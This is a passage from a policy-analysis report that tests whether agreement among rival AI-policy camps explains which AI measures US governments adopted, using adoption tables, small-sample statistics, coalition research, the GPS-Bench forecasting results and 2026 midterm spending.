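Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes at a special session in August 2025 and delayed the law to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, whose recommendations led to the replacement bill, SB 26-189, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May, days after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. Both chambers passed it within eight days, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1,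 according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the yearly assessments. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) sets out what remains:

- A company must tell people before it uses an automated system to materially influence an important decision about them.
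- If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- That person can ask to correct inaccurate data and have a trained human with the power to change the decision reconsider it, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

This law also includes human review, which may be the most useful part for someone who has just lost a job or a mortgage. Some accounts describe it as a notice-only law, which leaves out the review.

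The main duties in Colorado's ADMT Act apply from 1 January 2027. The state adopted final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). As of 4 December 2026, the law is legally binding but not in force, and the April court order still keeps the attorney general from enforcing it.

Business groups still object. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least a year after the final rules, and that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance. The Chamber's side has not published any either. "Costly" here mostly means that companies expected high costs, which was enough to make them fight the law.

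Colorado supports the explanation but suggests that cost may matter less when legislators vote than when companies are about to start paying. The state passed a costly law against harms with invisible victims, which the explanation would not have predicted. But the law's start date was almost 21 months away, and it never came into force. Colorado is also unusual because few state laws face a lawsuit from both Elon Musk and the federal government.

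Other states considered about a dozen broad bills of this kind in 2025, and none became law. Virginia's came closest, but its governor vetoed it. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) describes the narrower rights that many states prefer, such as the right to opt out of having personal data used for automated profiling.

### The plans' few exceptions

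None of the four camps made any of these laws one of its main requests, though the normal-technology camp came closest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched discrimination and worse working conditions among AI's systemic risks, and argue that such risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if their view of AI is right. But their recommendations mostly concern transparency, research and resilience, rather than laws against these harms.

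The halt camp's exception is a campaign to ban deepfakes, which is not in its plans. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, backed it in 2024. The campaign called for everyone who helps to make deepfakes to be held liable, including the companies that build the models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not do this, and the EU's ban comes much closer. Even if the campaign and the essay both counted as requests, they would come from two camps at most and concern different subjects.

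### What a list of shared measures leaves out

By July 2026, at least 14 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, though no plan had made them a priority. California and Connecticut had passed laws protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers, a measure that three camps arguably support. The chatbot laws suggest that a measure can pass without agreement between rival camps, although the whistleblower laws alone could give the impression that such agreement led to legislation.

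It could still have helped. States passed more laws on chatbots partly because legislators introduced more than 100 bills on the subject in 2026, about one in seven of which had become law by July. They introduced only a handful of frontier safety bills that year, and Illinois passed one. The chance that a given bill becomes law may not differ much between the two subjects, but there were so few frontier bills that one more success or failure would change the result.

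The comparison should also be between measures that the same government could have adopted. State legislatures cannot control chip exports to China, for example, while federal agencies could do so without the states' permission. California is the most useful place to look, because the same legislators and governor dealt with frontier models, chatbots and the use of software to dismiss workers within about two years. Governor Newsom vetoed a demanding bill and signed a narrower one in all three areas, even though two camps had asked for frontier transparency by the end of 2025 and no camp had made chatbots or dismissals a priority.

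## Did agreement come before adoption, and did it matter?

American governments have adopted eight of the eleven measures in the plans' table in some form, if voluntary steps count. None of the eight had the support of three camps when it was adopted. Three camps have agreed on chip location tracking, but no American government has adopted it, and it is still only a bill.

### The outcomes in one table

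The table covers federal and state decisions in the United States, where most of the relevant ones were made. The third column counts the camps that had asked for a measure in print before the decision, or by 4 December 2026 if there has been no decision. The last five rows are laws that the plans mostly did not address.

| Measure | Decision | Camps asking beforehand | Shared by December 2026 | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Reversed or stalled |
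|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Commerce rule, October 2022 | 0 | Yes | Enforced | Partly loosened, December 2025 |
| Government testing body | US institute, November 2023 | 0 | Yes | Voluntary | Bill to put it into law stalled |
| Whistleblower protection | California, September 2025 | 1 or 2 | Arguably | In force | No |
| Chip location tracking | None | 3 | Yes | Proposed | Stalled |
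| Published safety plans | California, September 2025 | 1 | No | In force | No |
| Incident reporting | California, September 2025 | 1 | No | In force | No |
| Independent audits | Illinois, July 2026 | 2 | No | Legally binding | No |
| Compute thresholds | Biden's order, October 2023 | 0 | No | In force in California | Federal threshold reversed, January 2025 |
| Security of model weights | Company promises, July 2023 | 0 | No | Voluntary | Bill with minimum requirements stalled |
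| Licensing | None | 2 | No | Proposed | Stalled |
| Halt or cap on training | None | 2 | No | No bill known | Not applicable |
| Sexual deepfakes | Federal law, May 2025 | 0 | No | In force | No |
| Companion chatbots | California, October 2025 | 0 | No | In force | No |
| Dismissal by software | California, September 2026 | 0 | No | Legally binding | No |
| Election deepfakes | California, September 2024 | 0 | No | None | Struck down in court, August 2025 |
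| Discrimination by AI | Colorado, May 2024 | 0 | No | Weaker replacement legally binding | Reversed, May 2026 |

Two of these entries are debatable. California makes developers publish how they protect their model weights but sets no minimum standard, so security counts only as voluntary. Licensing counts as proposed because the American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

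The adopted measures had the support of at most two camps beforehand, while the measures that no government has adopted had two or three. This difference is mostly due to timing, not to agreement making adoption less likely. A measure that governments adopt early will nearly always have few endorsements beforehand, because the camps have had little time to endorse it. No camp could have asked for chip controls before October 2022, because no plans existed then, whereas the camps have had until now to ask for chip tracking.

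### How the count changes

Regardless of dates, two of the four measures that are now shared are legally binding (chip controls and whistleblower protection), compared with four of the other seven. The rate is slightly higher for the unshared measures, at 57% against 50%.

If voluntary steps count as adoption, the testing body and the security promises also qualify. Three of the four shared measures (75%) were then adopted, compared with five of the seven others (71%). The European Union's measures give the same result without counting voluntary steps, because the EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself and the AI Act requires developers to secure the riskiest ones.

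The classification of whistleblower protection affects the result more than either of these choices. It is a shared measure only if an undated list from Hendrycks' advocacy group counts as a plan. Without that list, governments adopted binding versions of one of the three shared measures and five of the eight unshared ones. Including voluntary steps raises the counts to two of three and six of eight, so the unshared measures still have a higher adoption rate.

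The five laws that the plans left out can't be counted in these rates. They are in the table because they passed, but only about 12% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 passed. Counting the five would make it look as though governments adopt nearly anything the plans leave out.

Four main decisions came after three camps had agreed. The House science committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, but the bill then stalled. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing scheme. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. In November, the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to overseas data centres with Chinese customers.

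The last of these is the best candidate for a shared measure that became binding after the camps agreed on it. But the Commerce Department acted during the Nvidia scandal, and no plan is known to have influenced it. The testing scheme followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed officials. The scandal and the release are more obvious explanations for these measures than agreement among the plans.

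### How little so few cases can prove

Even a much clearer result could easily arise by chance, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. One example would be governments adopting five of six shared measures but only two of six unshared ones, which would probably lead most readers to conclude that agreement mattered.

Imagine twelve cards, one for each measure, with "adopted" written on seven of them. Someone shuffles the cards and deals them into two piles of six, "shared" and "unshared." The seven adopted cards can fall in 792 equally likely ways. In 90 of these, the shared pile gets exactly five adopted cards, and in 6 it gets six. The unshared pile does equally well in another 96. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is therefore

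p = (90 + 6 + 90 + 6) / 792 ≈ 0.24

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four (p of about 0.25). Researchers usually treat a difference as more than luck only if p is below 0.05. If governments had adopted all six shared measures and two of the six others, p would still be about 0.06. With twice as many measures and the same percentages as in the first example (ten of twelve against four of twelve), p would be about 0.04.

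A p-value of 0.24 means that if agreement made no difference, evidence at least this strong would still appear about 24% of the time. It is not the probability that agreement made no difference. The same evidence would also be unsurprising if agreement helped a lot, so the small sample can't settle the question.

The actual figures, two of four against four of seven, are even weaker evidence. They give a p-value of 1, because no other split of the six binding measures between the two groups is more likely by chance.

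The test also treats each measure as a separate case, but four of the six binding measures (whistleblower protection, safety plans, incident reporting and the compute threshold now in force) come from a single law, California's SB 53. If Newsom had vetoed the bill, the table would look very different, though the camps would have agreed just as much.

### Plans that follow governments

More cases would not fix the comparison if government actions influence the plans. Testing bodies are the clearest example. Britain and the United States founded theirs two years before a third camp asked for one. By then, such bodies were easy to recommend because working institutes already had staff and published results. Someone who looked only at the final table would see that governments had adopted a shared measure and might credit the agreement for its adoption.

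Research on lobbying has a similar problem. *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on American agency rules, distinguishes lobbying success (getting the desired result) from influence (causing it). It found little evidence that the campaigns directly increased success, and suggested that groups may decide whether to campaign partly based on their expected chance of winning. A group that campaigns only when it expects to win will have a good record even if its campaigns have no effect.

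### Leaving out what looks impossible

Plan writers can also improve their record by asking for less. The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on a US–China deal that the project considers unlikely, but Kokotajlo also has a list of modest measures for the present. The camp would look more successful if judged by that list instead of Plan A, though its influence would be the same.

A European study, *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), measured this difference between what experts want and what they expect. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey is designed to reach a consensus. The researchers invited 203 experts in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit groups.

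The experts rated several statements about the future for both desirability and likelihood. About 86% thought it desirable for the world to have robust treaties or international bodies for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. While 48% favoured severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, 9% expected them. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap."

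The experts' doubts about both have held up so far. The survey also fits the popularity of voluntary schemes. In the second round, 80% of the experts opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, yet the panel considered softer measures more probable. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that talk of an AI race widens this gap, since people may reject a desirable rule if they think it means losing.

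With 19 to 22 answers per round, one person's answer can change a result by about five percentage points. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, which probably made the panel more favourable to regulation. The study didn't sort the experts into camps, so it can't show whether rivals agreed. But it shows that informed people can want a measure while expecting it to fail. A plan that includes only what its author expects to pass would predict adoption quite well without affecting it.

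### Agreement on cheap or vague measures

People agree on a measure more easily when nobody has said what it would require. In their joint article, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that governments "can play a role in evaluating AI models," especially where national security is at stake. Two of the three endorsements that make government testing a shared measure come from that sentence. It could describe either CAISI's voluntary tests, which Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept, or a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, which they might well oppose.

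If that sentence is too weak to count as a request, only the halt camp has asked for government testing, so it is no longer a shared measure. If it does count, CAISI already satisfies it on a very small budget. Either way, the adoption of a voluntary testing body is poor evidence that rival camps can get governments to do something difficult.

Chip tracking is more specific and would cost companies more, and it has not passed. One case proves very little, but this one is consistent with governments adopting shared measures mainly when they are easy.

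### When the same groups write plans and bills

The last problem is that some groups both write plans and promote legislation. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was one of the outside sponsors of SB 1047. Six months after Newsom vetoed the bill, the center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with co-authors.

This matters most for whistleblower protection, which both SB 1047 and SB 53 contained. The measure would not count as shared without the national-lead camp's endorsement, which comes from the same advocacy arm. That group may have influenced the legislation directly, so it would be a mistake to count its endorsement as an independent prediction.

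The recorded connection is looser for SB 53. The AI Futures Project registered only as a supporter of the bill. Two months after Newsom signed it, the project's team joined Narayanan and Kapoor in asking for safety measures to be disclosed, as California had just required.

Links through staff are harder to establish. A former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director in April 2026 but was asked to leave too soon to have given any camp much influence. Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang ran when he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, later built a chemistry benchmark in partnership with CAISI. This shows a working relationship, but not that anyone at the company drafted government policy.

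Sponsorship records also don't identify who wrote which clause. A group may sponsor a bill and have most of its suggestions rejected, or it may supply the text without registering. Drafts and emails would be better evidence, but few become public.

### What political science says about diverse coalitions

Political scientists have for years studied the closely related question of whether policymakers respond more to a coalition whose members have different interests. The most relevant study of Congress is by Geoff Lorenz, who describes it in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He used records of which organisations publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and checked which bills a committee took up.

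Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Bills with large coalitions did somewhat worse than bills with small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions had no detectable association with the outcome. Lorenz thinks committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that might get through the later stages. Diverse support is a sign that a bill can appeal to members from many districts.

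This fits the history of CAISI fairly well, since both companies and advocacy groups wanted Congress to put it into law. Lorenz measured whether bills got committee attention, which is much easier to get than passage. The CAISI bills got that attention three times but never reached a vote in the full House or Senate.

His coalitions differ from the four camps. They consisted of organisations, such as trade associations and unions, that had taken a public position on a particular bill. Many of the people who write AI plans work for research groups and think tanks, and few represent an industry or a large membership. Although they disagree strongly about the future, a committee chair might see their four camps as one small interest.

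The usual reference on agency rules is a 2012 study by Nelson and Yackee. That study and two related ones used data on 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 public comments, according to Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019). According to Dodyk's *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (2024), Nelson and Yackee found that coalitions were influential if their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. Yackee (2019) cautions that most research on agency rules relies on observed patterns, which makes it difficult to establish causes.

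These findings are harder to apply to AI, because few of the main decisions went through the ordinary process of drafts and comments. Congress exempted chip export controls from most of that process, and presidents issued the 2023 and 2025 orders directly. The Commerce Department did seek comments on its proposed reporting rule, but Trump revoked the order it was based on before the department finished the rule. Where technical information did matter, companies had an advantage. Nvidia, for example, commented on the draft conditions for selling its H200 chips to China before the department settled them.

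Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, studied groups representing poor Americans before the welfare reform of 1996. These groups had little money, and she argues that they made up for it by working with very different partners. The coalitions combined their members' resources and conveyed information to policymakers. Her study is qualitative and concerns one large reform, so it is better evidence of how such coalitions can work than of how often they do.

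The closest parallel in AI policy is the defeat of the moratorium on state laws in July 2025. AI safety groups had much less money than the companies that wanted the moratorium, but child-safety campaigners, musicians and Republican governors also opposed it. That coalition was diverse in the sense political scientists usually mean. Few of its members had written a plan, and most had no view on superintelligence. They were also defending existing state powers, which Lorenz notes is easier than passing something new.

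Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, analysed 122 coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little. She argues that policymakers worry more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that coalition members work together better under pressure.

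Research on American agencies suggests the opposite. According to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), Maraam Dwidar studied nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015 and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions containing many types of organisation. Coalitions also had more influence when an issue attracted less attention. The results may differ because agency staff can decide technical matters quietly, while elected politicians have to consider voters. Junk and Dwidar also measured attention and success differently.

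If Junk's result applies to Congress, broad agreement on AI should matter more after the incidents of 2026 than it did before. There is little sign of this yet, but the House was away for much of the autumn. Lorenz found that diverse coalitions had a greater effect on committees when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, or the two chambers. That will be the case from January, so the new Congress will be a fairly good test of his finding.

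Dodyk warns against treating agreement as a sign of quality. In his mathematical model, two groups with different aims can lobby separately or together. Competing groups each have reason to reveal what they know, but a coalition may be able to withhold unfavourable evidence, because the policymaker can't tell whether it hid the evidence or never looked for it. Rival plan writers who sign a joint statement may similarly have less reason to point out problems with each other's proposals. This is only a theoretical possibility, and Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to criticise their co-authors' views in public.

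### A better test

A more convincing test would begin before governments made their decisions. Every unfinished bill will have lapsed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so researchers could publish a list of measures now. The list should include proposals that only one camp supports and proposals that no camp mentions. The researchers would also have to define adoption and set an end date in advance. Otherwise they could decide whether to count voluntary measures or only legally binding ones after seeing which gave the more interesting result.

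Each endorsement would need a date, a quotation and a link to a specific duty. Two people who didn't know the outcomes could read the plans separately and record whether each one recommends the measure, opposes it or doesn't mention it. Their disagreements would show how much of the agreement between plans depends on interpretation. An organisation's endorsement of a bill it had sponsored or helped to draft should go in a separate column.

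The researchers could then compare pairs of measures that are similar in most other ways. One possible pair is in the 2027 defence bill. Three camps support chip tracking, while no camp made a power for Congress to block chip sales one of its main requests. Both measures concern the same chips, and the same lawmakers will decide on them under pressure from the same companies. If Congress adopted only the tracking, that would be slight evidence that agreement helps a measure get adopted. But the two might easily pass or fail together, and then the comparison would provide no evidence either way.

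It would also help to ask a panel of experts beforehand how likely each measure was to pass, as Ojanen and colleagues did for theirs. If agreement among the camps matters, shared measures should pass more often than the experts predicted. This comparison would partly correct for authors leaving out hopeless proposals, because the forecasts should already reflect which ones look hopeless.

Having too few cases would still be a problem. If governments adopted 60% of shared measures and 40% of unshared ones, researchers would need roughly 95 measures of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Congress will never provide that many, but state legislatures might, since they introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. But only a handful of those bills concerned frontier developers, so the test would take several years or have to cover subjects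 the plans have so far ignored.

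## Security fit, industry acceptance, cost and public concern as predictors

Agreement among the plans does little to explain which measures governments adopted. Governments may instead have adopted a measure because officials saw a security threat, companies didn't object, it was cheap, or voters were angry. Once the outcome is known, one of these explanations will fit almost any decision, so a fair comparison needs definitions that someone could have applied before the decision was made.

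### Scoring a measure in advance

- Security fit: the measure's own text gives national defence or a foreign threat as its main purpose.
- Industry acceptance: most of the largest companies it affects have publicly supported it or stayed neutral.
- Low cost: those companies already do most of what it requires, and it would not cost them sales, expose them to large damages or stop them releasing products.
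- Public concern: a published poll finds most people worried about the problem it addresses.

Each test predicts that governments will adopt the measures that pass it and not those that fail. If the evidence is missing, the test makes no prediction.

Security fit is the easiest to score because it depends only on the proposal's text. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) offer a rubric that rates how strongly a proposal emphasises national security and four other aims, such as civil rights and competition. The rubric does not measure whether the proposal would work. They also warn that commercial chatbots, which some analysts now use to score bills, give different answers depending on the prompt and the model.

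Cost is much harder to score, since companies rarely publish estimates and have reason to exaggerate them before a vote. Industry acceptance can predict adoption only if it came first. OpenAI and Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom had signed it, when they had nothing to gain by opposing it, so their praise doesn't count as a predictor.

### Eight decisions in five cases

The US safety institute, chip controls, the two California bills, the moratorium on state laws and the federal deepfake law involved eight decisions in total. Anyone scoring them now knows the outcomes, so the table is more useful for ruling out bad predictors than for confirming good ones.

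| Decision | Security fit | Industry acceptance | Low cost | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls imposed, October 2022 | Right | No prediction | Wrong | No prediction |
| SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act signed, May 2025 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| US institute kept, June 2025 | No prediction | Right | Right | No prediction |
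| Moratorium removed, July 2025 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| H200 sales to China allowed, December 2025 | Wrong | Right | Right | No prediction |
| Overseas data-centre rule, November 2026 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No prediction |
| Correct predictions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

The chip controls had the same security purpose throughout, so that purpose can't explain why the government loosened them in December 2025. Trump also defended the H200 sales as a way to keep America ahead, and security fit isn't a very useful predictor if both sides of a dispute can claim it. Nor does it predict SB 53 and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed without a national-security purpose. It makes no prediction about the institute, because security was one of its several aims until the announcement that kept it open.

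The moratorium is the clearest case in which industry acceptance failed to predict adoption. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, and it would have saved companies money, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had objected to it, but most of the largest companies that took a public position wanted it. Companies also failed to get Congress to put the institute into law in 2024, despite their joint letter. They had more success against burdens such as SB 1047 and the H200 restrictions, but the Commerce Department still imposed the data-centre rule in November 2026, against Nvidia's interests.

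Cost is the only one of the four predictors that gets both the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53 right. The two bills dealt with much the same dangers, a year apart, so security fit and public concern predict the same outcome for both and must be wrong about one. Industry acceptance is also wrong about one, because several large companies still opposed SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it. But cost was right in only five of the eight cases, the same score as always predicting that the government would adopt or keep the measure.

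Public concern has the highest rate of correct predictions, but it is based on only four. The prediction for deepfakes is well supported. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites polls in which between 66% and 87% of people worried about deepfakes, compared with 56% about jobs and 55% about bias. The scores for the California bills are more doubtful, because people can be uneasy about AI in general without being concerned about the risks those bills covered. California's election-deepfake laws also failed in court despite public concern.

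### Forecasts for a larger set of policies

Eight decisions can't establish much, so a larger collection would help. GPS-Bench, a benchmark from the research group Lida Safety, contains 1,233 AI policy instruments, including bills, regulations and executive orders, from the United States and elsewhere. Le and colleagues built it mainly to test whether language models can predict whom a policy affects and whether it helps or harms them. They also test whether a model can identify which measures governments adopted.

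For these forecasts, the researchers give the model a measure's name and a summary, from which they have removed phrases such as "signed into law." The model predicts whether the measure was adopted or failed. All the test cases date from 2024 or later. The main forecaster is an old version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data officially end in September 2021.

Le and colleagues score the predictions by balanced accuracy:

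balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of adopted measures predicted correctly + share of failed measures predicted correctly)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most bills fail. Of the 558 AI-related bills that Le and colleagues found in Congress since 2015, 14 had become law. Someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 97% of the time so far, though some of the bills are still pending. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for bills that became law (0) and bills that did not (1), would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

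| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only, with no language model | 0.86 |
| The measure's name and summary | 0.80 |
| The same, plus dated events that came before it | 0.89 |
| Title only, on 329 American bills | 0.51 to 0.55 |

Knowing only a measure's jurisdiction was therefore a better guide to adoption than reading about the measure. This probably reflects how policies enter the collection. Congress publishes every bill it fails to pass, while many other governments mostly publish what they have adopted. With earlier events added, the predictions beat the jurisdiction baseline by 0.03. Le and colleagues think such events help because they indicate political timing, which seems reasonable given how the Nvidia scandal helped chip controls.

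Even these results may be inflated. Le and colleagues note that their summaries revealed the outcome for most American bills, which is why they also ran the test on titles alone. A title contains much less information than a summary, so leakage doesn't explain all of the drop to about 0.5. But GPT-3.5 also answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later, despite its official cutoff.

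A clean test needs measures that failed after a model's training ended, and Le and colleagues could find only three. They have saved predictions for 68 pending bills and can score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until then, GPS-Bench is mainly useful as a warning about baselines. If a list of shared measures contains many from California and few from Congress, an apparent effect of agreement could easily be due to different baseline adoption rates in the two legislatures.

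### Popular and cheap measures

In Appendix N.6 of the same preprint, Le and colleagues claim that measures pass when they address something the public worries about and cost the industry little, which is much closer to the four predictors. They scored eleven real measures from 0 to 1 for public concern and labelled the cost of each as low, medium or high.

All three measures with a concern score of at least 0.6 and a low or medium cost were adopted. They covered election deepfakes, scam calls using AI voices, and fake intimate images. Four of the five high-cost measures failed, including a licence for frontier models. The fifth, a set of binding transparency rules for general-purpose models, was adopted, and Le and colleagues attribute this to a strong regulatory culture in the region that adopted it. The average concern score was 0.68 for adopted measures and 0.47 for the others.

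The claim rests partly on data and partly on assumptions. The outcomes are real, and polls support the scores for deepfakes, jobs and bias. But Le and colleagues assigned the cost labels themselves, without giving compliance figures. The outcomes were also public by then, so they may have labeled some measures expensive because companies had defeated them. The same criticism applies to the cost column for the eight decisions.

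The sample is also very small, with only eleven measures, six of which governments adopted. If concern and cost made no difference, all three popular, cheap measures would still be among the adopted ones in 56 of the 462 equally likely sets of six, or about 12% of the time. Fisher's two-sided exact test also counts the opposite extreme, the 28 sets that include none of the three, which gives p = 84/462 ≈ 0.18.

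Le and colleagues also ran a simulation in which language models played politicians, companies and voters. It gave a frontier safety and liability bill much like SB 1047 a 35% chance of adoption, a ten-year moratorium on state laws 27%, and a ban on fake intimate images 85%. All three forecasts correctly predicted whether the measure would be adopted. Across 48 decisions, the simulation was right 77% of the time, but only 66% of the time on the harder ones.

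However, the researchers largely assumed that politicians respond to voters and costs, because they told the simulated politicians to care mainly about re-election, their party and the economy. The models may also have memorized some of the outcomes during training. Le and colleagues describe this forecasting exercise as superseded.

In the simulation, the chance of a frontier-model licence was 8% in normal times and 82% after a hypothetical AI attack on the power grid. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much less serious, so the forecast hasn't really been tested. But nearly five months after the break-in, no licensing bill is known to have had a vote in either chamber.

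The combined rule does fairly well on those of the eight decisions for which polls exist. It would have predicted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the end of the moratorium and the veto of SB 1047. It does badly on chip controls, which cost Nvidia a great deal and apparently did not respond to public demand. Security fit might better predict decisions by federal agencies, while public concern and cost might better predict decisions by legislatures. But this pattern comes from the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones.

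### The advantage of existing policy

To avoid relying on famous cases, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied what lobbyists ordinarily work on, including issues that never make the news, in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on.

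This gave them 98 issues, from trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. Most issues had just two sides, one seeking change and one defending existing policy. About 40% of the people and groups promoting an outcome were government officials, so the usual picture of outsiders pressing a neutral government is misleading.

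Little happened on most of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. They found that defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a side's success, and that it mattered more than how much money the side had. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in its review of their book that money still secures a place in the debate, and that defenders of existing policy often don't need to mobilise. *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) notes that academic findings on whether business gets what it wants are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

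A forecaster who always predicted that existing policy would continue would have been right about only three of the eight AI decisions: the veto of SB 1047, the survival of the institute and the end of the moratorium. The score is low because most of the cases are ones people remember, and people tend to remember changes. The same forecaster would have done very well on the 558 bills in Congress.

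This makes the moratorium's failure less puzzling. Its supporters had money and access, but they were trying to remove a power the states already had. It also helps explain why bills on CAISI have stalled despite support from companies, advocates and several camps, since a bill can lapse without strong opposition. Existing policy is a weaker obstacle to the Commerce Department, which can change chip controls without a vote in Congress.

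### Money and public opinion in the midterms

The 2026 elections should have gone well for opponents of AI regulation if money were decisive. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC report that investors and executives started Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. The Senate had removed the moratorium a month earlier. Leading the Future supports light federal rules and opposes different rules in each state. Its main rival became Public First, which wants stricter oversight.

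| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising totals are pre-election figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. CNBC's lower total of $78.5 million covers spending on federal candidates reported by 20 October. About three-quarters of it went to primaries, where a few million dollars can matter more.

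Leading the Future's higher success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. In the most expensive contest, it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost his primary by four percentage points. But Public First helped Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, win seats in the House.

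Some of the same donors also gave much more to ordinary party politics. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. Democrats won both chambers anyway. Many issues besides AI affected the election, so the result doesn't prove that voters rejected the industry's position. But "industry" is hard to describe as a single actor when Anthropic and OpenAI's president are paying for opposing campaigns.

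Lobbying money is harder to follow because American disclosure reports give one total for everything an organisation lobbied on, with no separate figure for AI. A small amount of direct contact, which campaign donation totals don't include, can also matter a great deal. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation into how the Commerce Department handled Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips. Commerce agents had been investigating the company for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

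The American public has wanted stricter AI rules for some time. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 72% of American voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 58% of adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In autumn 2026, 52% of registered voters in a CNBC survey thought companies should pause work on advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% disagreed. In NBC's exit poll on election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

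Congress has passed neither a pause nor any safety rules for frontier developers. Poll majorities alone may therefore predict adoption poorly, at least for measures that would cost the largest companies a lot. People can sincerely favour a rule and still vote based on the cost of living. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had poll majorities too, but it also addressed a harm with identifiable victims and had support from the main platforms and almost no opponents in Congress.

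### Could agreement work through these factors?

Someone who thinks agreement leads to adoption could object that the comparison is unfair. If rival camps endorse a measure, a governor can sign it with less fear of attack, and companies may decide that opposing it isn't worth the trouble. Agreement would then work by lowering political risk and making industry more accepting, so comparing only measures that companies already accepted would hide its effect.

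The moratorium's opponents were so varied that senators had little to gain by defending it. Its defeat supports the general reply that wide support for a position can change politicians' incentives, but it doesn't show that agreement among rival plans has the same effect, because the camps' agreement on other measures had nothing to do with the defeat.

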